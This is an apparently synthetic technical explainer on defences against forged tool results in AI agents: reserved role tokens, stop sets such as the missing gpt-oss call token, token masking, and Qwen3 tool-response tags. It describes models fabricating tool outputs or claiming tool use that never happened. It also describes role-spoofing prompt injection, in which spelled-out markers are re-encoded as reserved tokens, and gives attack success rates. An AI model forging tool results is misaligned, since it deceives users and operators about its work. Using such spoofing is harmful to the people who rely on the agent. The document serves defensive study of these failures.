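# Reserved role tokens and native function calling as barriers against forged tool results

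## How a tool call and its result reach the model

An AI agent is a language model that can use other programs, called tools, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a weather service. The model only reads and writes text, so it uses a tool by writing a request, the tool call, in a fixed format. A program around the model, the harness, finds the request in the model's output, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then continues from there.

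A language model can also write the tool's reply itself. For example, a weather service returns a short string of words and numbers, and a model can write a plausible one when no service has run. A forged tool result is text the model wrote where a tool's output should be. "Forged" refers to the text's origin and doesn't imply intent, and the content may even be correct. But the agent's later actions and what it tells the user then depend on data that no tool returned.

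Developers have three defenses against forged tool results. Reserved tokens mark which role each piece of text belongs to, a stop after each call halts the model before it can write the result itself, and a function-calling interface accepts results only from the harness. What each can prevent depends on how a conversation reaches the model, which a question about the weather can illustrate.

### One weather query, from message list to token sequence

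Developers keep a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role that labels who produced it: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person asking, assistant for the model, and tool for a tool's output. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* works through an example with Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download and run. The list begins with a system message ("You are a helpful assistant.") and a user's question about the current weather in Tokyo. The harness passes the list along with the definition of one tool, get_current_weather, which has a sentence on what the tool does and two parameters, a location and a temperature unit.

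The model's input is a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered entries in a fixed vocabulary, each standing for a word or part of a word. A chat template turns the list of messages into this sequence. Lambert (2026) prints a typical template in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is a short program that goes through the messages in order, puts a marker and the role name before each one and another marker after it, and joins the results. At the end, it can add the opening of an assistant message, which labels whatever the model writes next as the assistant's.

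Most of these markers are reserved tokens (also called special tokens or control tokens), which are vocabulary entries with their own id numbers that developers keep for structure. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that if markers were plain text, anyone who could get text into a message could write a marker and start a false message from someone else. With reserved tokens, a user who types out the characters of a marker gets several ordinary tokens instead, provided the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) doesn't convert typed text into reserved tokens.

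In the Tokyo example, the template first produces a row of tokens that ends with the opening of the model's turn. Gemma then writes a token that opens a call, the function name with the location "Tokyo, JP", and a token that closes the call. It then writes the reserved token that opens a tool result, and generation ends. The example code searches this output for calls, runs the matching Python function, and appends to the message list an entry with the call and the returned values (temperature 15, weather sunny). The template renders the longer list from the beginning, and the model runs a second time to write the answer.

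The table below goes through the finished row from left to right.

| Stretch of the row | Reserved tokens | Words and punctuation | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | start of sequence, start of turn | system; "You are a helpful assistant." | harness |
| Tool definition | start and end of definition, quotation marks around strings; then end of turn | the tool's name, description and parameters | harness |
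| Question | start of turn, end of turn | user; the question about Tokyo | user, through the harness |
| Opening of the reply | start of turn | model | template |
| Call | start and end of call, quotation marks | call, get_current_weather, location, Tokyo, JP | model |
| Opening of the result | start of result | none | model, on the first pass |
| Result | quotation marks, end of result | response, get_current_weather, temperature 15, weather sunny | harness |
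| Answer | end of turn | "The current weather in Tokyo is 15 degrees and sunny." | model |

Gemma uses a single reserved token as the quotation mark around every string in a definition, call or result. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, this token keeps braces and commas in a string from being mistaken for structure.

In this row, the result sits inside the model's own turn, and Gemma itself writes the first of the two reserved tokens that enclose it. No further boundary separates Gemma's correct output from a forged result. If sampling continued past that opening token, the next token would be the model's guess at what the weather service returned.

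### Roles are mostly ordinary words

Other templates arrange the call and result differently. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, has the developer append the result as a separate message with the role tool, but the template determines how that role appears in the model's input. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, describes tool results as "special user messages". The Qwen3 template ends the assistant's turn after the call, then opens a new turn under the role name user, with the result inside a pair of tool-response tags. The model therefore receives the result in a user turn, even though the developer's message list gives it the role tool.

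The role name itself is, in many templates, a word like any other. Edelman and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a reserved token that starts the message, followed by a non-special token such as "user" or "tool". The id numbers make this concrete. *Breaking the Block* (2025), a paper on interpreting the internals of chat models, lists them for two model families. In Qwen the word "user" is token 872 and "assistant" is 77091, while the markers for the start and end of a turn are 151644 and 151645. Qwen's ordinary vocabulary has 151,643 entries, so the two role names lie well inside it and the two markers just above. Meta's Llama models show the same split, with "user" at 882 and the structural markers from 128006 upward. (Gemma is less clear-cut. Google lists its role words among the control tokens, though they lack the brackets that set off the others.)

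Qwen therefore uses the same token, 872, for "user" in a role line and in the phrase "user manual". The token names a role only when it comes right after a start marker. All roles, including the tool's, share the same start marker, so a message is labelled with its role by the ordinary word that follows the marker.

Roles also determine which instructions take priority when two conflict. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, ranks the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Ranking tool messages last is a sensible precaution against instructions in web pages, but it does little against a forged weather report, which contains no instructions and succeeds if the model accepts it as fact.

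### One stream, and anyone's text can come next

Apart from the markers, nothing in the finished row shows who wrote what. In another of Lambert's examples, a model writes a few lines of code to compute the 50th Fibonacci number, the harness supplies an output block containing 12586269025, and the model then answers. But the number is correct and well known, so a model that had memorized it could have written the same block, including the tags, and produced an identical transcript.

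The mathematics of a language model draws no line here either. Write $h$ for everything in the row before the call, $a$ for the call and $o$ for the result. At every position the model gives a probability for each possible next token, and multiplying those along a string gives a probability for the string:

$$p(o \mid h, a) = \prod_i p(o_i \mid h, a, o_{<i})$$

The model assigns a probability to every string $o$ that could follow the call. After the Tokyo call, "temperature 15, sunny" has some probability, and so does "temperature 22, rain". In normal operation, the harness copies the real result into those positions, so nothing is sampled from this distribution. But the serving software, the program that builds the token sequence, samples from the model and parses its output, could sample a result at any time by continuing to sample after the call.

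A language model has to be trained to stop at the end of its turn. After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text of every kind, it continues whatever text it is given. In Lambert's example, a model at this stage is given a question about the capital of France and might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. In a training exercise that accompanies the book, a small pretrained model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps on example conversations, it answers briefly and ends with the proper token.

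Reserved tokens keep outsiders from typing a boundary, because the tokenizer determines which token ids typed characters become. The model can still generate a boundary itself, because it selects token ids directly, without a tokenizer. Those ids must include the reserved ones, or Gemma could not open a call or end a turn.

### Where the three barriers act

The earliest barrier is in training. Developers teach tool use by training the model on complete records of agents at work, making the recorded tokens more probable by lowering a quantity called the loss. Tool outputs appear in the records as context, but developers usually leave them out of the loss so that, as Lambert puts it, the model does not learn to predict the system that processed the call. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, makes this a firm rule, and *ReToolSQL* (2026), on models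 that query databases, adds that training on returned rows would reward memorizing the database. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, express the choice as a weight $\lambda$ in the loss $-\big(\sum_{A}\log p + \lambda\sum_{O}\log p\big)/\big(|A|+\lambda|O|\big)$, where $A$ is the set of tokens the agent wrote and $O$ the set that came from tools. With the usual $\lambda=0$, the model isn't trained to write tool results, but it isn't penalized for writing them either, and it has already learned how in pretraining. The skill fades somewhat, as Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with $\lambda=0$ predicted terminal output worse than the base model did. They nonetheless recommend $\lambda=1$. After a further round of reinforcement learning, their smaller model solved 7.2% of a set of terminal tasks on a single try, against 5.6% with $\lambda=0$, though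 the larger one did slightly worse on single tries and improved only over repeated ones. Their reasoning assumes that a deployed agent never writes its own tool results, which, with $\lambda=1$, depends on the other two barriers.

The second barrier acts during sampling. The serving software draws one token at a time and ends generation when it draws a stop token, provided its settings list the right ones. After a call, control passes to the harness, so the model has no chance to write the result itself. The stopping point depends on the template. Gemma's output ends on the token that opens the result. A Qwen3 model ends its whole turn after the call, so to forge a result in the official format, it would have to continue past the end-of-turn marker and write a new start marker, the word "user" and a tool-response tag before the invented weather result.

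The third barrier is the interface. In native function calling, the model uses a format it was trained on, and the program calling the model has separate fields for tool calls and results. The older alternative, a prompted loop, describes the tools in the prompt and passes calls and results back and forth as plain text. Hugging Face writes, "A model cannot actually call the tool itself." The model can only request a call, and the developer's code runs the tool and returns the result. Commercial interfaces work the same way. In one of OpenAI's, as Lambert notes, each result comes back as a separate item with the id of the call it answers, and Anthropic has one type of block for calls and another for results.

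Google's example code adds an entry to the message list that contains only the calls it found in the model's output and the values returned by running them. If the model had failed to stop after the call and had gone on to write that Tokyo had rain, the code would still have found the call, run the function and recorded 15 degrees and sun. The input to the second pass would not include the invented rain.

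The interface keeps track of who submitted a result but doesn't check whether it is true. In the Hugging Face example, the developer types the temperature, 22, into a tool message by hand, and the template renders it like any other. The function in Google's guide returns 15 degrees and sunny for every city. When a user in Seoul asks whether it is a good time for a run, Gemma calls the tool, gets this fixed result and recommends the run. That result is genuine by the definition used here, because a tool produced it.

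### Three kinds of false result

A model can put a false result into a conversation in three ways, and they leave different things for a barrier to catch.

Marker forgery is a forged tool result enclosed in the real reserved tokens. Text imitation is a forged tool result written in ordinary text to look like a real one. A bare claim states that a tool was used or returned something, without a call or an imitated result. The two-line examples below show each type for a query about the weather in Tokyo when no weather service ran. Italics stand for reserved tokens.

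| Kind | First line from the model | Second line from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Marker forgery | *start of call* get_current_weather, location Tokyo *end of call* | *start of result* temperature 22, weather rain *end of result* |
| Text imitation | Calling get_current_weather for Tokyo. | Tool result: temperature 22, weather rain |
| Bare claim | I have just checked the weather service for Tokyo. | It is 22 degrees and raining. |

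All three barriers could help prevent marker forgery. The training mask keeps the model from being trained to write the second line. A stop at the end of the call, or at the token that opens the result, would end generation before the model wrote the temperature. The serving software could also forbid the result markers by setting their probability to zero, although for Gemma it would have to allow the opening marker, which is part of a correct call. A harness that builds the next sequence only from calls it parsed and values it received would leave the forgery out.

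When a model imitates a tool call and its result in plain text, the text contains no reserved token, so the serving software doesn't stop generation unless someone has also configured it to stop at a particular string such as "Tool result:". The training mask doesn't cover the imitation either, because it applies to recorded tool output and the template treats the imitation as assistant text. If such passages appear in the assistant messages of the training data, they count fully toward the loss.

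A harness could still detect an imitated result without inspecting the text, because the imitation arrives in the field for the assistant's text and leaves the field for results empty. But the assistant's text ordinarily goes back into the message list, so the model reads its own imitation on the next pass. According to Edelman and colleagues, a model can work out who produced a passage from the structure around it or from the passage's own style and meaning. They give structured data as an example of content that looks like tool output. A model that relies on style could therefore mistake its own imitation for a real result from the service, despite the assistant role label.

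A bare claim is even harder to detect because it has no markers or telltale layout, and the same words could be the honest final answer to a query in which the service had run and reported rain. The stop and the training mask therefore have nothing to act on. The interface does show the harness that get_current_weather was not called, but a person or program still has to read the sentence, recognize it as a claim about a tool, and compare it with the list of calls.

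## gpt-oss and the stop token missing from its settings

gpt-oss-120b stops after each tool call only if the number for the right stop token is in a list in its settings. OpenAI published the open-weight model in August 2025 without that number, and a user found that it kept writing after its own tool calls. A later change added the number, and users then complained that the model made only one call at a time. The settings, the change and a sample of the output are all public, so readers can follow the failure almost token by token.

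### How generation ends

The serving software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and checks whether its id is in a short list, the stop set. If it is, generation ends and the harness receives the output. If it isn't, the model computes new probabilities for the longer sequence and the software draws again. Write $x_t$ for the token drawn at step $t$, $E$ for the stop set and $N$ for the maximum number of steps. Generation then ends at step

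$$T=\min\{\,t : x_t\in E \ \text{ or } \ t=N\,\}$$

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, stops generating when the latest token's id is in a list of stop ids. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide that comes with a toolkit for preparing models, describes this check as a plain equality test ("EOS" stands for end of sequence). If a model spells out the characters of a stop token in ordinary tokens, the test doesn't detect them and generation continues. Transformers can also search the decoded text for a chosen string, which suits prompted loops.

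A model's folder can contain three files that name an end token, and the tokens they name can differ. According to Forgather, Transformers takes its list of stop tokens from generation_config.json, or from config.json if that file is absent, and never uses the tokenizer's own end token. A developer can also override the list for a single request. For Qwen3, the list contains 151645, the end-of-turn marker from the earlier example, and 151643, which marks the end of a text.

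Only the sampling loop uses this list, so anyone can edit it without retraining the model, and the list doesn't affect what the model would write next.

### A list with one id too few

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on its own chat format, harmony. A harmony message opens with a start token (200006) and a header that lists the author, a channel and sometimes a recipient. The models write their reasoning on the analysis channel, their tool calls on the commentary channel and their answers on the final channel.

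Three reserved tokens can close a message. The end-of-message token closes a piece of reasoning, after which the model normally begins another message. The call token (200012) closes a tool call, and the return token (200002) closes the final answer. A correct stop set must therefore include the call and return tokens but leave out the end-of-message token, because stopping there would end generation after the reasoning, before the model had called a tool or answered.

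OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025 (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The larger model's generation_config.json listed two end tokens, the return token and 199999, which also serves as padding, but not the call token. Yet Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), a guide published the same day, tells developers to recognize a tool call by the call token at its end. Nothing in the published list would make Transformers stop generating at that token.

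Within days, a user reported in *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion on OpenAI's page for the model, that the file was missing id 200012 and that after a call the model "kind of goes off the rails". The post is undated, but a later one in the discussion includes a prompt dated 10 August 2025. The user's test script avoided the problem by passing all three ids with the request, and its output correctly ends on the call token.

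dkundel-openai, an OpenAI account, and Cuenca, a member of Hugging Face's staff, made the repair in a commit, a recorded change to a project's files. According to its title, the commit configures the call token as an end token. In late October, the file list of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* showed the same rounded age of three months for this commit and the launch files, which puts the repair in August as well.

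### Two calls and the start of an answer

The next complaint appears in *Parallel Tool Calling not working in latest commit*, another discussion on OpenAI's model page. In parallel tool calling, a model writes several calls before any result comes back. A user had asked for the weather in San Francisco and Japan and supplied a tool that takes one location. The model's reasoning included a plan to call the tool for San Francisco and then for Japan, but its response, dated 28 October 2025, contained only the San Francisco call. Another user compared versions and found that parallel calls worked before the commit and failed after it.

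The diff by dkundel-openai and Cuenca shows that the commit adds the call token, 200012, as a stop token. The line with 199999 is deleted and re-added with a comma, and 200012 follows on a new line. The San Francisco response is consistent with this, since generation ended right after the first call. Some of the later posts misread the change. One user wrote that it "removes" the call token as a stop token and asked how anyone could then know when to stop, and the next poster quoted this and agreed that it was confusing.

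The discussion also includes output from a run that did not stop at the call token. The user wanted the resistance of a copper wire and an aluminum wire, and the model had a function called calculate_resistance. The table presents the output in order.

| Part | What the model wrote | Does it follow the format? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | analysis channel; a plan to call the function twice; end-of-message token | yes |
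| Header of the first call | start token, "assistant", channel token, "commentary", the function as recipient, a label for JSON (a text format for data), message token | yes |
| First call | length 5, area 0.01, resistivity "copper"; call token | yes, and the harness should take over here |
| Header of the second call | "commentary", message token | no: start token, author, channel token and recipient are missing |
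| Second call | length 5, area 0.01, resistivity "aluminum"; call token | the arguments are fine, but they have no recipient |
| Next header | "commentary", message token | no: the same parts are missing |
| Prose | "The resistance of a wire is given by..." | no result has come back |

When the model generates the first call token, a loop with the original stop set compares 200012 with 200002 and 199999, finds no match and continues sampling. The model then generates the word "commentary", from the middle of a header whose beginning is missing. It goes on to generate a second set of arguments without naming a function, so a harness would have to guess which one to call. In harmony, a commentary message with no recipient is normally a preamble, a note that tells the user what the model is about to do. Under a strict reading, both the aluminum arguments and the prose after them are therefore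 part of a note to the user.

The quotation breaks off before any number, so it contains no forged tool result. The model skipped the tool results and started on the answer, which could have been right in this case. Resistance is resistivity times length divided by area, and copper's resistivity is about $1.7\times10^{-8}$ ohm-metres. If the lengths are in metres, the copper wire's resistance is about $8.5\times10^{-6}$ ohms, which a model can calculate without a tool. If the question had been about the weather, a model that skipped the results would have had to invent a temperature.

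If the model had gone further and written a complete message in the tool's name, the outcome would have depended on the serving software. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, has a function that drops any output message whose author isn't the assistant. According to a comment in the code, such a message is a tool's reply, for example a search result, and doesn't belong in what the client receives. The function would drop a forged reply too, but it would keep any assistant messages that the model wrote later in the same pass, with the forgery in its context. The user could then get an answer based on an invented result without seeing that result. Another function in the same file, for chat requests, raises an error when the output contains more than two messages.

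### Taking the token out again

With the repaired list, the model can no longer make parallel calls, so two calls take two passes instead of one. The loss is limited, because a harness that returns San Francisco's weather starts a second pass, in which the model can make the call about Japan.

Two people working with gpt-oss-120b wanted the single pass back and deleted 200012 from the file, according to their post from after 9 December 2025. Parallel calls worked again, but the model seemed to be hallucinating. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a set of tests of tool use, they also frequently got context-window errors, which occur when the sequence is too long for the model. They suspected endless tool calls or hallucination but gave no counts. Their account is brief, but it fits how the loop works, because without the call token in the stop set, generation can end only if the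 model happens to produce one of the other two tokens or reaches the length limit.

The official file for gpt-oss-20b also includes 200012, as shown by xaibie's *gpt*, a proposed edit that would have removed it. Copies of the model can still lack this token. In February 2026, witflag's *generation_config.json*, part of a duplicate of gpt-oss-120b, had all three ids, but TLLMC's *generation_config.json*, uploaded the following month with another model of the gpt-oss type, has only the original two. Whether that model runs past its calls depends on the software that serves it. For example, vLLM has a function that gets the stop tokens from OpenAI's harmony library, so software that relies on this function doesn't need the file to list the right tokens.

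### Was the model trained to stop?

One user in the discussion had found a report in the harmony project that gpt-oss writes a tool call and then hallucinates content after it. The user guessed that OpenAI had never trained the model to stop after a series of parallel calls, and had added the stop token to cut off the hallucinated content, losing parallel calls as a side effect. The user asked OpenAI to confirm this.

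OpenAI had not replied in that discussion by August 2026, though users appealed by name to the account behind the commit, and one of them asked whether the model was ever meant to make parallel calls. In the earlier discussion, the same account had explained that the model writes the return token at the end of an answer but that later prompts replace it with the end-of-message token, whereas the call token always stays. That settles how to write a past call into a prompt, but not what the model learned to do after a call.

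The other evidence suggests that gpt-oss had little or no training on parallel calls, which is slightly different from the guess. Hugging Face says in its launch guide that the model "only calls one tool at a time", and a comment in the published chat template assumes at most one call per message. The output about the wires also supports this explanation, because its first header is complete but its second lacks the start token, the author, the channel token and the recipient. A model with much practice at consecutive calls ought to write the second header as well as the first. If OpenAI also left tool results out of the loss, as developers usually do, then the text after a call token in the training records didn't teach the model how to continue. One quoted output is weak evidence, though, and OpenAI could easily settle the question.

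Results with the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, suggest that allowing only one call per output barely affects performance. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, built a harness for the model that works directly on harmony's tokens. If the model outputs several calls at once, or a call together with a final answer, the harness treats this as an error and has the model try again. With this harness, the model solved 60.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, at its high reasoning setting, compared with OpenAI's published figure of 60.7%. At the medium setting it solved 53.3%, compared with OpenAI's 53.2%.

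Mavrin's harness checks output after the model has written it, so it can catch errors that the stop set lets through. Mavrin reports that the model rarely departs from the format if the harness uses harmony and offers the tools the model knows from training, and that it recovers on a retry when it does. Still, rare errors add up over a long run. OpenAI recommends sampling settings that leave the model's probabilities unchanged, so unlikely tokens are occasionally sampled. If a model went wrong after one call in a thousand, the probability of at least one such error in a run of 100 calls would be $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. Programming tasks of this kind can easily take more than 100 steps.

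### Why the start token cannot be banned

A stop set acts after a token has been drawn. Serving software can also act beforehand by masking, which means setting the probability of unwanted tokens to zero and scaling up the rest so that they sum to one again. If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $B$ is the set of banned tokens, the software draws from

$$p'(v)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } v\in B\\[4pt]\dfrac{p(v)}{1-\sum_{b\in B}p(b)} & \text{if } v\notin B\end{cases}$$

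Any token the model never needs to write is an obvious candidate for a ban. At first sight the start token qualifies, because the chat template already supplies it for the assistant's reply. Banning it would seem to rule out forged tool messages in correct harmony format, which have to begin with it.

But the template opens only the first message of the reply. gpt-oss typically writes at least two messages, its reasoning and then a call or an answer, and it writes the start token between them itself. The sample outputs in the August discussion and the output about the wires both show this. A developer who assumed that gpt-oss never emits the start token would break nearly every reply.

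Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model has just closed its reasoning and gives the start token a probability of 0.96, the word "commentary" 0.03 and the return token 0.01. Masking the start token leaves a total of 0.04, so "commentary" rises to $0.03/0.04=0.75$ and the return token to 0.25. The mask would raise the chance that the model writes a header with its beginning missing, as it did after the first call about the wires, from 3% to 75%. In the other 25% of cases, the model would end its turn without an answer.

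A workable rule has to depend on the state, meaning on what the model has just written. The start token stays available, but once the model has drawn it, the software allows only the word "assistant" as the next token:

$$p'(v \mid x_{t-1}=200006)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v=\text{assistant}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to "assistant", 0.0008 to "functions" and 0.0002 to "user" after a start token. In harmony, a tool's message has the tool's name as its author, such as functions.get_weather, so "functions" in this position is the first step of a marker forgery. The rule sets its probability to exactly zero, however long the run. The rule doesn't affect real results, because the harness inserts them without sampling.

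The software must be able to apply such a rule to token ids. In *Specifying special tokens*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, participants compare two programs for constrained decoding, a technique hosted interfaces also use to keep call arguments valid. llguidance lets a developer name a reserved token as a single unit in a grammar. xgrammar treated reserved tokens as plain text at the time, so it could not apply the rule, which requires distinguishing the real start token from the same characters typed out.

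OpenAI's harmony library already tracks the state. The forum post *HarmonyError* describes an error that a user got from the library while running a benchmark on vLLM. Token 200002 had arrived where the parser expected the start token, 200006. The parser checks tokens only after the software has drawn them, so it could reject the output but not prevent it. A mask would use the same state to rule out invalid tokens before the software draws one.

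Even so, the rule about "assistant" would not have helped with the two wires. It would never have applied, because the model wrote "commentary" without a start token after the first call. Stopping at the call token does prevent that output, but it limits the model to one call per pass. To allow several calls safely, the software would need another rule that permits only a start token (to make another call) or the return token (to finish) after a call token. The model would still have to choose between the two, and masking the other tokens doesn't train it to recognize when it has made enough calls.

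## Qwen3's tool-response markers and what tokenizers protect

A stop set or a mask works on token ids. The tokenizer assigns those ids to text before a model reads it, and by default the tokenizers of popular open-weight models turn the typed characters of a marker into the reserved token. The usual setting for preventing this doesn't cover the markers that Qwen3 puts around tool results. A model could therefore spell out a tool result and its markers in ordinary text on one pass, then read the result back inside real markers on the next.

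### Two tags in a user turn

Qwen3 receives each tool result in a user turn, between an opening tool-response tag (token ID 151665) and a closing one (151666). A user's message has the same start marker, role word and end marker, so only the two tags distinguish a tool result from text a person wrote.

The tags look like HTML, but each is a single token. In *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user printed the 26 entries that a Qwen tokenizer adds to its ordinary vocabulary. Each has an id, a string and a flag that marks whether it is special. The flag is true for the start and end of a turn, and false for twelve entries, including the tags around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. All of them are reserved tokens in the sense used so far, since each has its own id and serves as structure, but "special" in the tokenizer's settings is a narrower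 label.

The label has a use unrelated to security. When software decodes a model's output ids into text, it normally deletes the special tokens, and Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* gives this as the default. A harness that looks for tool calls in the decoded text needs the tool-call tags to remain. That is probably why Qwen declared them "special: false", although the forum thread doesn't include Qwen's reasons.

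### What the splitting option splits

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) describes how a typical tokenizer handles these entries. The tokenizer keeps a table of added tokens and searches the text for their strings before the ordinary algorithm splits the rest. Any match becomes the reserved id, whether the string came from the chat template or from a stranger who typed it into a web page.

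According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the split_special_tokens option makes the tokenizer split special tokens like other text. The option is off by default and applies only to entries flagged as special. When it is on, Qwen3's typed start marker becomes six ordinary tokens, but a typed tool-response tag still becomes the single token 151665. The tokenizer raises no error, so a developer who tests the option only on the start marker will think it works on the tool-response tag too.

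Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, counted how many popular models have this gap. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that have a chat template and a tokenizer that loads without custom code. For each model, they encoded every added token's string with the option off and on, and looked for strings that stayed a single token both times and that an attacker could place in a message.

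The 400 models share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option missed at least one marker for tool calls, tool results or reasoning. Those 33 configurations left between one and nineteen markers exposed, with a median of four. Qwen3 has six exposed markers and DeepSeek-V3.1 has thirteen, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss have none. The count includes reasoning tags as well as tool tags, so somewhat fewer than 255 models may have exposed markers around tool results.

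Yang and colleagues got a similar figure from a separate audit. From the 400 most downloaded text-generation models, they tested the 256 that had a chat template and a tokenizer they could test. All 256 converted a typed marker into its reserved token by default, and 56.6% still did so with the option on. Among the 59 Qwen models, the share was 84.7%. They counted only tokens that a model's template wrote in their test conversations, which may partly explain why their percentage is lower than Zhan and colleagues' 64%.

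Serving software doesn't necessarily stop outsiders from typing the reserved tokens that mark boundaries. Zhan and colleagues put the strings of six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results in vLLM 0.11.0, and each string reached the model as a reserved token.

### From a spelled-out tag to a reserved token

The following example is a deduction from how tokenizers behave, and none of the works discussed here records such a case. Suppose Qwen3 should have called the weather service for Tokyo but instead uses ordinary tokens to write an opening tool-response tag, an invented temperature and a closing tag.

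1. During sampling, the tag arrives as several tokens: a bracket, pieces of the words and another bracket. A stop set that contains 151665 finds no match. A mask that bans 151665 doesn't help either, and it slightly raises the probability of every other token, including the bracket that begins the spelled-out tag.
2. The harness decodes the output into a string and saves it as an assistant message. The string doesn't record which tokens produced it.
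3. On the next request, the template joins all messages into one string and the tokenizer searches it for the added tokens. It finds the characters of the tag and inserts 151665.

The model imitated the markers in ordinary text, but after the tokenizer processes that unchanged text again, the model reads a forged result between the real reserved tokens. The outcome depends on whether the marker is flagged as special and whether the model wrote it as a reserved token or as ordinary text. The table assumes that the software deletes special tokens when it decodes.

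| What the model wrote | Stored string | Next request, option off | Next request, option on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-response tag as its reserved token | contains the tag | reserved token | reserved token |
| Tool-response tag spelled out | contains the tag | reserved token | reserved token |
| Start-of-turn marker as its reserved token | marker deleted | no marker | no marker |
| Start-of-turn marker spelled out | contains the marker | reserved token | ordinary tokens |

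Deleting special tokens thus removes a start marker that the model generated as a special token but keeps one that it spelled out in ordinary tokens. A tool-response tag is always re-encoded as a reserved token.

A sample program in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B*, a copy of Qwen's page for the model, renders the conversation as a string, passes the string to the tokenizer, decodes the reply with special tokens removed and updates the history for the next turn. Zhan and colleagues deliberately split a marker into ordinary tokens in their own prompts, but tokenizing the finished text again as one piece merged it back into the reserved token. Their test on vLLM covered user messages and tool results but not assistant messages. The distinction between these message types disappears in Qwen's sample program because the tokenizer receives a single string.

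The damage is limited partly because a lone pair of tool-response tags would come back inside an assistant turn, where Qwen's template never puts a tool result. To reproduce the official format, the model would also have to write the turn-change markers before the tags, though with the option off those markers would be encoded as reserved tokens too. The chain also breaks if the harness reuses the original token ids on the next pass or removes stray tags before saving a message.

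### What the token adds to the text

The round trip matters only if a model treats a reserved token differently from the same characters in ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues tested this with prompts that have byte-identical text but different token ids. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a model reads a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the model then calls the attacker's tool. In their version, the planted text also imitates the end of the tool result and the start of a system message, so the instruction appears to come from the developer.

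Encoding the forged markers as ordinary tokens removes the reserved ids, but it also lengthens the prompt by 7 to 33 tokens, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behavior by itself. The control prompt therefore keeps the reserved ids and cuts ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into as many extra pieces. Zhan and colleagues define the value of the reserved token as

$$\Delta=\text{success}(\text{reserved ids, extra tokens elsewhere})-\text{success}(\text{markers as ordinary tokens})$$

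The extra tokens alone made almost no difference. The control's success rate stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unaltered attack's.

The table gives attack success rates in percent over 400 cases in which the attacker wanted a harmful action. In the plain-words column, the same instruction has a label such as "System:" in place of the markers. The last column subtracts the plain-words rate from the ordinary-tokens rate to show roughly how much the markers' appearance adds.

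| Model | Plain words | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as reserved tokens | Added by the token (Δ) | Added by the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 8.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 58.2 | −11.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 60.0 | 11.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 58.6 | −4.9 |

When the attacker wanted to steal data instead, the gaps were 50, 66 and 39 points on the last three models and almost zero on Qwen3-8B. So for three of the four families, the reserved token made a difference of 39 to 66 points, while markers in ordinary tokens did little better than plain words and sometimes did worse.

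Qwen3-8B is the exception. Most of the attack still works without the reserved tokens because the model recognizes the text of its own markers. Capitalizing the first letter of each spelled-out marker, which leaves its length and token count unchanged, reduced the attack's success by 39 points on this model and by less than 10 on every other. The 8-point gap is also less certain than the rest. It was 4.9 and 6.9 points in two more samples of 400 cases and wasn't significant in every run, though a run over all 510 cases gave a significant gap of 7.1 points.

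Qwen3-8B normally reasons in writing before it acts. With reasoning switched off, attacks using reserved tokens succeeded slightly more often, while the success rate of attacks using ordinary tokens fell from about 75% to 36%. The gap between them widened from 8 percentage points to 50. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model responds directly to a reserved marker but needs reasoning to recognize that a spelled-out one is meant to start a new message. Turning reasoning off to save time would make Qwen3-8B harder to fool with imitated markers, but it wouldn't help against real ones.

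They also tested which property of the reserved tokens causes the effect. A model turns each token id into a list of numbers, its input vector, before processing it. On Llama-3.1, they kept the reserved tokens but replaced their vectors. The attack still succeeded in 98.4% of cases with the vector of the most similar ordinary token, and in 58.4% with the average of the vectors of the spelled-out pieces. On Qwen3-8B, neither replacement did better than ordinary tokens. The model has access to the id only through the vector, so an ordinary token can have the same effect if its vector is close enough.

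The effect seems to come from training on conversations. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after that training by measuring how much higher each scored the attacker's tool than the user's, in logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities). In Qwen3-1.7B, reserved markers added 0.15 logits to this difference before training and 7.82 after it. Since adding $x$ logits multiplies the odds by $e^x$, the markers multiplied the odds of the attacker's tool by roughly 2,500 after training. For Qwen3-8B the factor was only about 2. During this training the markers appear only at real boundaries, which would teach a model to treat them as reliable.

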